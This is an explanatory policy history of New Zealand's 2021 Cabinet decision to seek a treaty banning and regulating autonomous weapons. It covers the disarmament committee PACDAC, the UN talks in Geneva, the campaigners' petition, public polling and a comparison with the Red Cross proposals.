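# New Zealand's 2021 policy to seek a ban on autonomous weapons, and the advice of its disarmament committee (PACDAC)

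## PACDAC and New Zealand's years without a policy, 2013 to 2020

In November 2021 New Zealand's government adopted a policy of seeking new international law to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. A foreign minister had promised a national policy more than eight years earlier, in July 2013. For most of that time New Zealand attended United Nations talks on these weapons without saying whether it wanted a treaty. The government already had a standing adviser, the Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control (PACDAC), which Parliament created by statute in 1987. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) leads on autonomous weapons policy and also serves as the committee's secretariat.

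### The weapons and the talks in Geneva

In Newshub's *New Zealand Government pushes for international ban on 'killer robots'* (2021), Phil Twyford, the disarmament minister who announced the 2021 policy, gave a common definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention" ("engage" means attack). The term used in the United Nations talks is lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which means much the same thing, and campaigners say "killer robots". States have no agreed definition, as MFAT's *New Zealand submission to the UN Secretary General on autonomous weapon systems* acknowledges. A summary from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists some possible definitions. One covers only a machine that escapes all human control after activation and stands outside the chain of command, which few armies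 would want. Another covers any rules-based system that can switch to an autonomous mode, a far larger class.

People who debate human control of weapons usually describe the human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. For example, an armed drone might be searching for enemy vehicles. With a human in the loop, the drone may find a vehicle and propose it as a target, but it doesn't fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the drone selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can call it off. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the attack.

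On-the-loop weapons are the hardest to classify. Such a weapon can complete an attack with no further human act, so it fits Twyford's definition, but a government can still describe it as under human control. Definitions of the loop also vary. Welsh (2019), in *Regulating Lethal and Harmful Autonomy*, a paper from the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, drafted two versions of a possible treaty text. The stricter one requires a human between the selection of a target and the attack. The other accepts a human in a "wider loop", which includes the earlier step of defining the classes of target the weapon may attack. Noel Sharkey, speaking in Geneva for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ICRAC (2018), warned that control is more nuanced than any of these labels. Campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control", which means that people understand and command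 a weapon well enough for someone to be responsible for each use of force.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, including one that bans blinding lasers. States began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016 to continue the talks. Any interested state may attend, along with UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered campaign groups, as Wareham (2018) explains in *Report on Activities*. At its first meeting, in November 2017, the group concluded that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies fully to these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. IHL governs conduct in war and includes the duties to tell civilians from combatants and to avoid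 excessive civilian harm. Everyone could accept the group's conclusion because it left open whether existing law is enough.

The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that a large majority supports. In May 2018, Wareham counted at least 32 states that wanted to negotiate new law, including 26 that called for an outright ban, and about a dozen that were opposed. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had explicitly rejected any such negotiation at a meeting in April 2018. New Zealand also attended that meeting, but it was not listed among the states that wanted new law, those that called for a ban, or those that opposed negotiation.

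Supporters of a ban could also seek a treaty outside the CCW, as states had done for landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). New Zealand had belonged to the core group of countries behind each treaty, and much of the later criticism of its silence on autonomous weapons drew on that history.

### A committee with a minister in the chair

The statute that made New Zealand nuclear-free also established PACDAC. According to *Aotearoa-New Zealand's Nuclear Prohibition Law*, the law grew out of alarm at nuclear testing in the South Pacific and at the risk of nuclear war, and Parliament passed it despite considerable opposition from the country's allies. Most of the *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987* concerns nuclear and biological weapons. Its long title also includes the wider aim of promoting "an active and effective contribution by New Zealand" to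 disarmament and arms control, and the five sections on the committee fall under that aim.

The committee has four functions. It advises the foreign minister on disarmament matters "as it thinks fit", so it can give advice on a new kind of weapon without being asked. It advises the prime minister on how the Act is working. It publishes reports "from time to time", and it recommends grants for projects that help the public understand disarmament.

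The committee has nine members. Under section 18, the Minister for Disarmament and Arms Control chairs it, and the foreign minister appoints the other eight for renewable terms of up to three years. The foreign minister can remove them only for incapacity, neglect of duty or misconduct, but may issue directives about the committee's procedure. The foreign minister also receives the committee's advice, which makes it unusually close to ministers for an outside adviser. Under the Act, Winston Peters was chair in 2019 as disarmament minister, and Twyford was chair in 2021. Peters was also foreign minister in 2019, so he received the advice of the committee he chaired. More recently the chair has gone to an associate foreign minister, according to Peters in *New Public Advisory Committee On Disarmament And Arms Control*. MFAT's *PACDAC (Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control)*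 names him as Todd McClay and gives 31 December 2027 as the end of the current members' term.

The Act does not require the government to follow, answer or publish PACDAC's advice. The committee can publish reports itself, but the Act sets no timetable.

In November 2015, Harris (2015) made a freedom-of-information request, *Activities of Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control*, asking MFAT when PACDAC had last advised a minister or published a report. The political blog No Right Turn (2016) published part of the reply. The latest written advice the ministry could find was a letter from 2009, and the latest publication was a 2003 study of small arms in the Pacific. MFAT said acting chairs had "periodic conversations" with ministers, but it had no record of them in its files. No Right Turn concluded that the committee had failed in its core purpose for six years. This slightly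 overstates the evidence, since the chairs may have advised ministers in those conversations. Still, MFAT could find no written PACDAC advice on any subject from 2013 to 2015, when New Zealand was supposed to be developing a policy on autonomous weapons.

### "Listening mode"

Peace Movement Aotearoa, a national network of peace groups, launched the New Zealand arm of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. The next month the campaign wrote to the foreign minister, Murray McCully, asking the government to work out its policy and make it public (Scoop, *Killer Robots Campaign and the UN Human Rights Council*, 2013). McCully replied in July that the government had "not as yet developed a firm policy" but would keep attending international discussions and would "develop national policy in this area" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *New Zealand experts weigh in*).

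At the first CCW meeting, in May 2014, New Zealand made a short statement that identified human control as a subject for further legal and ethical work. At the second, in April 2015, it made no statement and said it was in "listening mode". Mary Wareham, a New Zealander who worked for Human Rights Watch in Washington and coordinated the global campaign, attended the second meeting. She wrote for Human Rights Watch (2015) that no country with similar disarmament credentials had been as quiet, "except perhaps Belgium". She speculated that the reason might be overstretched diplomats or a recent speaking tour by Ron Arkin, an American advocate of "ethical" military robots. She also noted that the government had abolished the post of disarmament minister in 2011 and called its disarmament ambassador back to Wellington, leaving one diplomat in Geneva.

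McCully's office gave its own reason twice that year, first in RNZ's *Activist disappointed by stance on killer robots* (2015) and then more fully in an August statement to the *Otago Daily Times* for Munro's *Machine Gunners*. The statement said that the technology did not yet exist, and that New Zealand would form a position "in concert with other governments" once it was clearer what impact the technology was likely to have and where to draw the line between automated and autonomous weapons.

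Waiting made some sense, because a small country gains little by committing itself to a definition that nobody else will use. But every government could wait for the same reason, and Robert Patman, a professor of politics at the University of Otago, doubted that states would reach an agreement if left to themselves. The Geneva talks also kept failing to draw the line between automated and autonomous weapons. States still had no agreed definition when New Zealand adopted a policy, so the 2015 test would have postponed a decision indefinitely.

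### Existing law as the answer

Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern's government restored the disarmament portfolio in February 2018. In August, the New Zealand campaign complained in a statement published by Scoop, *Killer robots*, that the country's position was still unclear. The AI Forum of New Zealand had recommended that year that the government review its position and consider a leading role in the push for a treaty. New Zealand's delegation in Geneva had begun to speak again. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists New Zealand as speaking in both April and August, on human control and on the options for new rules.

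By the session in late March 2019, New Zealand had a position of sorts. According to Human Rights Watch, it told the meeting that states could develop and use autonomous weapons as long as the weapons passed a legal review and their users followed the law. Each state conducts its own legal review before it fields a new weapon, to check whether its forces could use that weapon lawfully. Human Rights Watch objected that once autonomous weapons existed, they would spread beyond careful states, including to armed groups with no regard for the laws of war.

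In March 2019 a group of New Zealand researchers wrote to Peters asking him to back a ban. One signatory reproduced the letter on his blog, Universal Machine, as *LAWS = Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019). The researchers quoted the New Zealand delegation's claim that "meaningful human control could be ensured through a human on the loop", with programmed limits on what the weapon could attack and a means of disengaging it. As technical experts, they doubted this because engagements often move too fast for a person with an "abort" button to exercise real control. They also cited research on human factors showing that people are bad at monitoring autonomous systems over long periods, so a supervisor may not notice when to intervene. Programmed limits on targets don't solve either problem.

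Alistair Knott, a computer scientist at the University of Otago, took this further that July with Michael Winikoff and Stephen Cranefield, in Victoria University of Wellington's *Time to take LAWS into our own hands* (2019). They said they had nearly 60 fellow signatories. They wrote that a weapon with an abort button can still operate without one, so its owner can disable the button, coerce the overseer, or replace the overseer with a program that does nothing. They also addressed the best argument for such weapons, that machines might make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers and so kill fewer civilians. They replied that this assumes war would otherwise stay the same, whereas cheap autonomous drones would let a handful of people send a swarm against anyone of a given skin colour or political party.

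The three would have exempted existing defensive systems that shoot down missiles, and they would have extended a ban to weapons that cause lasting injury without killing. The exemption is a little awkward for them, because missile defence is also too fast for close supervision. It suggests that they cared at least as much about what a weapon targets as about whether a human controls it.

Peters was not persuaded. In a reply that Peace Movement Aotearoa dates to 16 April 2019, he told campaigners, "Our view is that international law already sets limits" on these weapons. He said New Zealand would use the existing law to make sure that meaningful human control always remained. A footnote in a later Human Rights Watch survey attributes the same words to a New Zealand statement from 2017, so he was probably repeating an established position.

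### The select committee and the survey

On 2 May 2019 Parliament's Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Select Committee, a panel of MPs separate from PACDAC, heard a briefing on autonomous weapons. Wareham asked for New Zealand to lead negotiations on a global treaty and called its position "meek and timid, weak and insufficient", Newshub reported. MFAT officials told the MPs that international law already banned these weapons implicitly and that the ministry was pushing to make the ban explicit, according to RNZ's *MPs urged to take strong stance on killer robots* (2019). They said that it was hard to agree on definitions, and that they did not want to push too hard for a ban yet because they hoped to bring as many countries along as possible.

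This is hard to reconcile with what New Zealand had told the Geneva meeting five weeks earlier. Perhaps the officials meant that a weapon beyond human control could never pass a legal review, in which case the two statements mean much the same. But the MPs understood that such weapons were already prohibited and the rule only needed to be written down, whereas a listener in Geneva would have understood that they were allowed under certain conditions.

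When a reporter told Peters that Wareham wanted him to lead the campaign, he declined to treat "such a serious issue so flippantly with an off-the-cuff comment". Ron Mark, the defence minister, said that he personally disliked the idea of machines deciding to kill and thought that New Zealand's position was the same. David Seymour, leader of the small ACT party, joked about sending Ardern to frighten Vladimir Putin's robots. According to Peace Movement Aotearoa, which had taken a side in the argument, members of the select committee repeatedly urged a principled position, but no policy followed.

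In Geneva that August, Russia and the United States again dismissed a treaty as "premature". States then agreed to hold four more weeks of talks over 2020 and 2021 and to aim for results by a review conference in December 2021, but the pandemic upset the schedule.

Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (August 2020) surveyed the 97 countries that had spoken publicly on the issue since 2013. Thirty had called for a ban. Canada's prime minister had told his foreign minister to advance international efforts towards one, while Australia saw no need for a new treaty. The four-sentence entry on New Zealand notes that the country called in 2013 for governments to work with civil society and had attended every CCW meeting on the subject since 2014. It also records the "legal, ethical and human rights" concerns that Peters had expressed in 2019 and his reliance on existing law. Peace Movement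 Aotearoa called New Zealand's stance "disappointingly weak" and urged voters to question the parties about it before that year's general election.

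## PACDAC's advice and the making of the policy, November 2020 to November 2021

Phil Twyford became disarmament minister in November 2020, after Labour won the general election, and so became chair of PACDAC. He consulted allies, officials, campaigners, the technology sector and the public before a Cabinet committee approved a policy of seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons on 16 November 2021. PACDAC's role is hard to trace. The clearest record of its view is a submission to Parliament supporting a campaigners' petition, which its members may well have made after Cabinet had decided.

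### The petition and PACDAC's submission

The New Zealand campaign launched the petition, "Act Now on Killer Robots", on 10 December 2020. The petition asked Parliament to pass a law against developing, producing or using lethal autonomous weapons in New Zealand, and to urge the government to support negotiations on a treaty banning them. Because of the pandemic, the campaign handed it over online, on 28 September 2021 according to Scoop's *New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. Parliament formally received it two days later.

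The requested domestic law would bind New Zealand's own forces, companies and researchers as soon as it passed, but it would not restrict anyone else's weapons. The requested treaty could restrain other countries, but only those that joined. The campaign told MPs not to wait for the treaty before passing the law, because states would need years to negotiate and adopt a treaty even after talks began.

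PACDAC's appointed members, the outside experts who sit alongside the minister, backed the petition. In a December 2022 statement on Scoop, the campaign wrote that all the supporting submissions had highlighted the urgent need for domestic action. It listed the PACDAC members' submission, an open letter from AI researchers, a youth appeal, and submissions from eight organisations and individuals. The statement doesn't quote the PACDAC members or give their reasons, so it's unclear whether they shared the campaign's argument about slow treaties.

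The campaign does not date the members' submission either. They presumably made it after the petition reached Parliament at the end of September 2021 and before MPs reported on it in November 2022. *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture*, issued by the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on 30 November 2021, describes the campaign's own submission as "recent", so some submissions were arriving around the time of Cabinet's decision. MPs were still considering the petition in April 2022, when they heard from the campaigners in person. The PACDAC members could therefore have made their submission before or after 16 November 2021. Even if they made it before then, it was addressed to MPs and was not advice to the government.

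The committee may also have advised Twyford directly, but the only minutes discussed here end before he took office, so they can't contain advice on his policy. John Luke, in *Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control OIA request*, asked MFAT in June 2020 for all PACDAC minutes since January 2017, citing the ministry's statement that the committee met two or three times a year. Lee (2020), replying for the ministry that August, released the minutes with some passages removed to protect privacy and the "free and frank expression of opinions by departments". The minutes may record what members thought about autonomous weapons under Winston Peters.

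The minute of the decision, New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), does not mention PACDAC. Twyford, the committee's chair, attended the meeting and could have passed on its members' views. Nanaia Mahuta, the foreign minister, whom PACDAC advises by law, is not listed as present. The committee could still have influenced the decision, since its members' opinions may have shaped Twyford's without being recorded. The policy deals only with international action, so if the members pressed Twyford for a domestic ban before November, they did not get one.

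On 1 December 2021, the day after he announced the policy, Twyford spoke at a PACDAC webinar. Graham, a committee member, gave a reply, which he published in *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2021). He called nuclear disarmament the most important security issue and proposed three goals for New Zealand, none of them about autonomous weapons. His assigned topic was nuclear weapons, so the speech is poor evidence of what the committee thought about other issues.

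A list of briefings that Twyford (2022) released under the information law shows more regular contact in 2022. It includes papers for PACDAC strategy sessions in February, June and September, and for an extraordinary meeting in March on the war in Ukraine. The list starts in February 2022, so it does not show whether he held similar sessions while he was making the policy.

### Campaigners on the committee

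The date of the petition submission matters partly because PACDAC's membership changed. Kennedy Graham, who directed the New Zealand Centre for Global Studies, served from 2019 to 2021. An official list, FYI's *PACDAC Members, 2022-2025*, gives the eight people appointed for the next term:

| Member | Other role |
|---|---|
| Mary Wareham (deputy chair) | Advocacy director, arms division, Human Rights Watch |
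| Edwina Hughes | Coordinator, Peace Movement Aotearoa |
| Andrew Chen | Technology ethics researcher, University of Auckland |
| Kevin Clements | Director, Toda Peace Institute |
| Martin Donoghue | Chief executive of the RSA, the veterans' association |
| Jamila Homayun | Head of international projects, Habitat for Humanity New Zealand |
| Lucy Stewart | Programme manager, Disarmament and Security Centre |
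| Dylan Maynard | Graduate student in strategic studies |

Wareham had coordinated the global campaign against killer robots until March 2021. The list shows one earlier term for her on PACDAC, from 2007 to 2012, which implies that she was not a member while Twyford was making the policy. Hughes coordinated the New Zealand campaign, and the petition was in her name. The list shows no earlier term for her, so she too probably joined for 2022. If so, neither woman shaped the policy as a committee member, though both were campaigning for a treaty at the time.

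The overlap matters more for the petition. If the members made their submission in 2022, Hughes sat on a statutory committee whose members were endorsing her petition. The campaign's December 2022 statement cited PACDAC's support without mentioning that the campaign's coordinator was by then on the committee. Peace Movement Aotearoa was more open in a government review of space policy. Hughes stated in *Space Policy Review Consultation Submission Form* that the organisation's coordinator belonged to PACDAC.

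The appointed members made their own submission to that review. Wareham sent PACDAC's *Submission from appointed members of the Public Advisory Committee* (2022) on 31 October on behalf of seven members. It does not discuss autonomous weapons, but it shows how the members work without their chair. They questioned officials in person, then criticised the business ministry (MBIE) for both promoting and regulating the space industry. They also wanted New Zealand to refuse to launch any payload that might help to command or guide a weapon prohibited under New Zealand law. That recommendation would have covered autonomous weapons too if Parliament had passed the law that the petition sought.

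So the members were willing to disagree with the government, but their independence from the campaign is more doubtful. When ministers appointed a peace activist, a former soldier and a journalist in 2000, they said the committee's input would add to the advice already available from officials and non-governmental organisations, according to Scoop's *Disarmament advisers appointed*. It adds less when the same people lead both the organisations and the committee, so a minister who heard from the campaign and PACDAC in 2022 was not getting two separate opinions.

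On the other hand, few people specialise in these weapons, and a rule against appointing campaigners would have excluded some of those who knew most about them. Wareham had worked on the campaigns for the landmine and cluster munition treaties and edited annual reports on whether states complied with them. Among the other members, Donoghue spent more than 35 years in the military, specialising in bomb disposal, and Chen trained in computing. If they also supported the petition, their agreement is better evidence than that of Wareham or Hughes, who had already committed themselves publicly.

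### Twyford's consultation

In the announcement that Inside Government reprinted, Twyford said that a disarmament strategy launched earlier in 2021 had already pointed towards "legally-binding prohibitions, rules and limits". He also discussed the subject at universities. The notice for one discussion, Victoria University of Wellington's *Working together for disarmament*, listed autonomous weapons among "future challenges", alongside the long-standing work on nuclear disarmament, and said that little was known about young New Zealanders' views.

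The fullest account of the process comes from Human Rights Watch (2021), which took part in it and wanted a treaty. Twyford talked to New Zealand's main multilateral allies and addressed a symposium of New Zealand and foreign experts in April. In August he hosted a "Dialogue on Autonomous Weapons Systems and Human Control" at Parliament, with speakers from Human Rights Watch, the New Zealand Red Cross and other non-governmental organisations. When the Delta variant of the coronavirus reached the country that month, the remaining events, including webinars and a consultation with young people, moved online. Twyford also seems to have attended the petition handover, since the speaker from the aid agency CWS (2021) greeted him by name.

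Many of the people at the public events favoured new law. Twyford also needed agreement from officials and from the Defence Force (NZDF), which had more to lose. He described an "inclusive process with the Defence Force" and other parts of government, and his announcement addressed interoperability (the ability of New Zealand's forces to operate with those of its partners) and the technology sector. By the time of the Cabinet decision, officials had also set up an informal cross-agency working group to settle the details of New Zealand's position.

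Hughes, who had spent eight years criticising the government, said that she was impressed by the effort to secure "all-of-government and tech industry agreement on a principled position". Her comment does not make clear what the agencies and companies had agreed to, and it is easier to agree that there should be a treaty than to agree on which weapons it should ban.

### The survey

MFAT commissioned a public survey to inform the policy, according to MFAT's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The polling company Colmar Brunton questioned 2,000 people and found that 72 percent opposed the use of autonomous weapons. Among women, 81 percent were opposed, compared with 62 percent of men. Opponents outnumbered supporters in every age, ethnic, regional, income and education group.

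With a random sample of that size, the headline figure would have a margin of error of about two points, and chance could not plausibly explain the 19-point gap between women and men. Ipsos polled 20,505 adults online across 28 countries for the campaign between November 2020 and January 2021. Its *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reported that 61 percent opposed lethal autonomous weapons, 21 percent supported them and 17 percent had no opinion. New Zealanders may have been more opposed than most, but the comparison is rough because different companies ran the two surveys and may have asked different questions.

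The wording of the survey question matters a great deal, but Human Rights Watch reported the New Zealand figures without it. Someone who pictures a drone hunting people will probably answer differently from someone who pictures a ship's gun shooting down missiles, and both weapons can fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. Twyford told the August dialogue that the survey also showed strong support for government action to ban or limit these weapons. That finding gave him good grounds for dropping the old reliance on existing law, but it was much less help in deciding how much to ban, because it didn't separate support for a ban from support for limits.

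### Allies and industry

Three University of Canterbury researchers, Moses, Ford and Troath (2021), doubted that public opinion would be enough. In The Conversation on 19 August 2021, soon after the dialogue at Parliament, they noted that New Zealand had still not joined the 30 states calling for a ban. They described Twyford's statements as alternately "bullish and reserved" and attributed the difficulty to politics and economics.

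The political obstacle was New Zealand's military partners. The United States and Australia were investing heavily in robotics, AI and autonomy, and wanted systems that would let their forces coordinate more closely in battle. If New Zealand led a movement to ban or regulate those systems, its forces might be shut out of joint exercises that used them. New Zealand was also under pressure to take a harder line on China, and the three thought that neither the foreign nor the defence ministry would want another disagreement with the country's partners.

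The economic obstacle was domestic. New Zealand companies and universities work on computer vision, robotics and swarm intelligence, all of which other countries could build into weapons. A rule strict enough to keep this technology out of foreign weapons might also stop profitable civilian research. Many engineers supported a ban or regulation, but the rewards of military work attracted others. The researchers compared this with the existing dispute over Rocket Lab, the American-owned company that launches US military payloads from New Zealand.

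They therefore thought it premature to hope for another "anti-nuclear moment". They suggested that the government find out what relevant research was under way in New Zealand and which autonomous systems Australia and the United States were likely to field. They also wanted sustained talks with industry and defence partners, and more openness about any talks that had already begun. They wrote that New Zealand could pass the domestic law that Hughes's petition sought, though it would meet the same opposition, and that an attempt might expose a lack of serious commitment to principle.

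The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions offer a reasonable reply to the argument about allies. New Zealand joined both while the United States stayed out, and the two countries' forces continued to work together. The comparison is limited, though, because an army training with a partner that has banned cluster bombs can leave them at home more easily than it can leave behind software that runs through its sensors, communications and weapons.

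Cabinet's decision three months later showed that the researchers had been too pessimistic about a treaty, though their account of the pressures was more accurate. In approving the policy, ministers noted that some autonomous weapons had potential military benefits and that New Zealand's close military partners were pursuing them. They left out domestic legislation, which would have immediately limited New Zealand's own forces and companies. Concern for allies and industry would explain that choice, but so would a simpler wish to see what other states could agree on before writing a definition into New Zealand law.

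## What Cabinet agreed in November 2021, and the objections to it

On 16 November 2021 the Cabinet External Relations and Security Committee agreed that New Zealand would seek a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot predict or control well enough, and rules for the others. It did not agree to oppose every autonomous weapon, or every weapon that selects people as targets. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern chaired the meeting. Judging by the title of a second minute in MFAT's *Proactive Release*, full Cabinet considered the same paper. Twyford announced the policy on 30 November.

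### The terms of the decision

In the Cabinet minute, ERS-21-MIN-0046, ministers placed these weapons on a "spectrum of autonomy". At one end were "existing acceptable systems", and at the other were future weapons designed to work with no human control at all. They noted that the risks generally increase with autonomy and recognised that weapons at different points on the spectrum may need different controls. Risk also depends on where a weapon is used. A ship's missile-defence gun can do much more harm beside a busy harbour than in mid-ocean, even though it is equally autonomous in both places.

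Ministers agreed that new rules for these weapons were urgent, partly "to enable the realisation of their potential military benefits". Presumably they reasoned that armed forces will use a weapon more readily once they know it is lawful.

The main change was the commitment to seek a treaty. Winston Peters had relied on existing law, but ministers now agreed to "advocate for a legally-binding instrument" with limits on both developing and using autonomous weapons. China, by contrast, said it supported a ban on using them but not on developing or producing them, according to a Washington Post report that The Nation Thailand reprinted. Ministers also agreed to support non-binding guidelines, declarations and norms as interim steps, "without prejudice" to binding rules later, so New Zealand could sign a declaration and still seek a treaty.

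Weapons reviews became less central to New Zealand's position. In 2019 it had presented states' legal reviews of their own new weapons as one of the main safeguards. In 2021 ministers agreed to support stronger reviews alongside specific bans and limits. The Government's *New Zealand submission to the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024) later explained why reviews were not enough. States have no common standards for them and need not share the results, and even an honest reviewer may be unable to tell how an autonomous weapon will behave on a particular occasion.

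Ministers wanted the CCW's review conference the following month to give the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva a "forward-leaning mandate", but they did not define the phrase. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted New Zealand to propose a more definite mandate, to start negotiating a treaty.

Ministers also agreed to seek a leading role in a coalition of states, experts and civil society groups, and to work in "any other credible fora that emerge". Human Rights Watch welcomed this openness because it thought eight years of inconclusive CCW talks were enough. It preferred a stand-alone process like those for landmines and cluster munitions, and its second choice was the UN General Assembly, where states had negotiated the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The word "credible" left New Zealand some room to stay out of new talks, since a government could decide that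 talks without the main military powers were not credible.

### The test for a ban

Cabinet agreed that New Zealand would pursue an "express prohibition" on systems "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal or ethical requirements". It would seek controls on other systems to ensure "sufficient human control or oversight" throughout their lifecycle. The Cabinet minute does not use the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". "Oversight" is probably a weaker requirement than control, because a person can oversee a weapon without approving any of its attacks.

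Applying the test means judging how well users can foresee what a weapon will attack and how far they can limit or stop it, and then whether this is enough to meet legal and ethical requirements. The legal requirements are definite, such as the duty to tell civilians from combatants. Ministers did not list any ethical requirements, so that part of the test is much less definite. Someone who believes that a machine should never choose to kill a person could read it as banning every weapon that does so, while someone who cares only about civilian deaths might think it adds little to existing law.

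A smaller problem is that "not predictable or controllable" usually means neither predictable nor controllable, so a weapon that behaves unpredictably but can be reliably switched off might escape the ban. The New Zealand campaign's summary, "unpredictable and uncontrollable", suggests the same reading. Ministers probably meant to ban any weapon that seriously failed on either count, but the drafters of a treaty would have to settle the point.

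The International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2021), had published a more specific proposal in May, six months before the decision. It made three recommendations:

- a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons";
- regulation of the rest, through limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, together with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off in time.

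New Zealand's policy resembles the Red Cross's first and third recommendations and leaves out the second. The first recommendation is somewhat stricter than New Zealand's test because it requires that a weapon's behaviour can be explained. A weapon based on machine learning might perform reliably in trials even if nobody could explain why it struck one object and not another. That weapon would fail the Red Cross test but could pass New Zealand's.

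Both tests depend on the word "sufficiently". When the Red Cross position appeared, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that if states took it up, the debate would move to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable autonomous weapon". In August 2022, Sian Troath of the University of Canterbury made a similar complaint about New Zealand's policy in *Australia's pursuit of 'killer robots' could put the trans-Tasman alliance*, writing that its ambiguity made it difficult to work out which systems the country wanted to ban or regulate.

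### Three weapons

The Phalanx is a radar-guided, computer-controlled gun that defends a ship against missiles. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute, according to the Royal Australian Navy. In June 2025 the New Zealand Defence Force (2025) said the Phalanx was the only autonomous weapon system it used, and that the gun had been in service for decades. The Defence Force added that it was using AI only for research and trials, which implies that it did not count the Phalanx as AI.

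The Phalanx is almost certainly one of the ministers' "existing acceptable systems", though they did not name it. The crew know what kind of object it will fire at, and it protects only the space around the ship. It fires 75 rounds a second, so nobody can approve each shot, and human control consists mainly of deciding when and where to switch the gun on. The gun would also be allowed under the position of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC listed shipboard air defence among the autonomous weapons already in use, and an incoming missile is a military object with nobody aboard. The ICRC would regulate the gun, for instance by limiting its use to places without civilians, such as the high seas away from shipping lanes and fishing areas.

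A newer role for the gun is harder to judge. New Zealand upgraded the Phalanx on its two frigates to also counter small fast boats and helicopters, according to Bohemia Interactive Simulations' *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System Trainer*. A small boat has people aboard and may be a fishing boat. If a sailor chooses the specific boat to fire at, the gun is not acting as an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. If the gun selected boats automatically near a port, its use would exceed the limits the ICRC suggested. Under New Zealand's test, the result would depend on how reliably the gun could tell a hostile boat from a civilian one.

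The second case is a munition that flies over a bounded area and strikes a vehicle matching its target profile, the set of sensor readings that represents a target. The user knows the area and the type of vehicle, but not which vehicle the munition will hit or when. The ICRC considers all autonomous weapons inherently unpredictable in this way to some degree, so New Zealand would have to decide how much unpredictability to accept. If the munition searched an empty desert for tanks for twenty minutes, a commander could probably foresee the results well enough to obey the law, and New Zealand would regulate the weapon. The commander could not foresee the results well enough if the same munition searched a town for trucks all day.

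New Zealand's wording applies the ban to "systems", so it is unclear whether this munition would be banned entirely or only barred from use in towns. The ICRC's wording covers weapons "designed or used" in an unacceptable way, so it can ban using the munition in a town without banning the munition itself.

The ICRC also suggested limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. A tank would qualify, but a truck may be military only while an army is using it, and the army may stop using it between the launch and the strike. A bus might also match a profile meant for military carriers. So the ICRC would probably accept the search for tanks if the munition stayed under supervision and the user could call it off, but it would not accept the search for trucks in a town. The proposed ban on weapons that target people does not seem to protect a tank's crew, because the ICRC gives naval vessels,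 which also have crews, as an example of a suitable target.

The sharpest difference concerns weapons that select people as targets, such as a sentry gun set to fire at anyone who enters a strip of land along a border. In 2021 the ICRC knew of remote-controlled sentry guns that selected human targets but needed an operator's permission to fire, and companies had already offered versions that needed no permission. The ICRC would ban those versions however reliable they were. Its ethical reason is that software should not determine who lives or dies. Its legal reason is that whether people are surrendering, wounded or taking part in the fighting depends on their conduct and its context, and can change after someone activates the weapon. The landmine treaty already bans one weapon that people set off themselves, the anti-personnel mine.

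New Zealand's test does not settle this case. The manufacturer could argue that the gun is predictable, because it shoots everyone in the strip, and controllable, because a guard can switch it off. A critic could answer that a gun that shoots surrendering soldiers breaks the law however predictably it does so. The critic has the better argument, and New Zealand's officials came close to making it in 2024, when they wrote that it "remains to be seen" how autonomous weapons will tell combatants from protected people. But a manufacturer with better sensors could reopen the question. The ethical requirement would then stop the gun only if states agreed that it is wrong to delegate a killing to a machine at all. Under the ICRC's ban, states would not have to repeat that argument for each new weapon.

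### The announcement and the headlines

Twyford's announcement used stronger language than the minute. In the text reprinted by Inside Government, he called a future in which machines decide to take human life "abhorrent". In the version Newshub reported, he added that New Zealand would work with friends and allies "to make sure this never comes to pass". Taken literally, this went further than Cabinet had agreed, because it would commit New Zealand to opposing any weapon that decides to kill people, including a predictable sentry gun.

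Twyford also said the evidence suggested that "fully autonomous" weapons were not yet on the battlefield. He needed the word "fully" because the Phalanx fits the definition of an autonomous weapon he gave in the same announcement. Even the narrower claim was open to dispute, since the Washington Post cited a United Nations report that drones able to operate without human control had "hunted down" soldiers in Libya in 2020.

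But the announcement accurately described the policy itself, which was to push for law "to ban and regulate" autonomous weapons. Diplomats call this a two-tier approach. Some of the coverage left out regulation. Newshub's headline mentioned only an international ban. RNZ's *Government keen to play lead role in banning and regulating killer robots* (2021) mentioned both in its headline but opened with a treaty "banning the use of killer robots". RNZ also defined the weapons as able to "select and kill people", which excludes autonomous guns that target missiles.

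In the United States, Democracy Now! (2021) reported that New Zealand would join an "international coalition demanding a ban". The Post counted at least 30 countries that wanted a total ban, a position New Zealand had not adopted. Human Rights Watch described the two parts of the policy correctly but also wrote of a "decision to commit to a ban".

### Allies and technology companies

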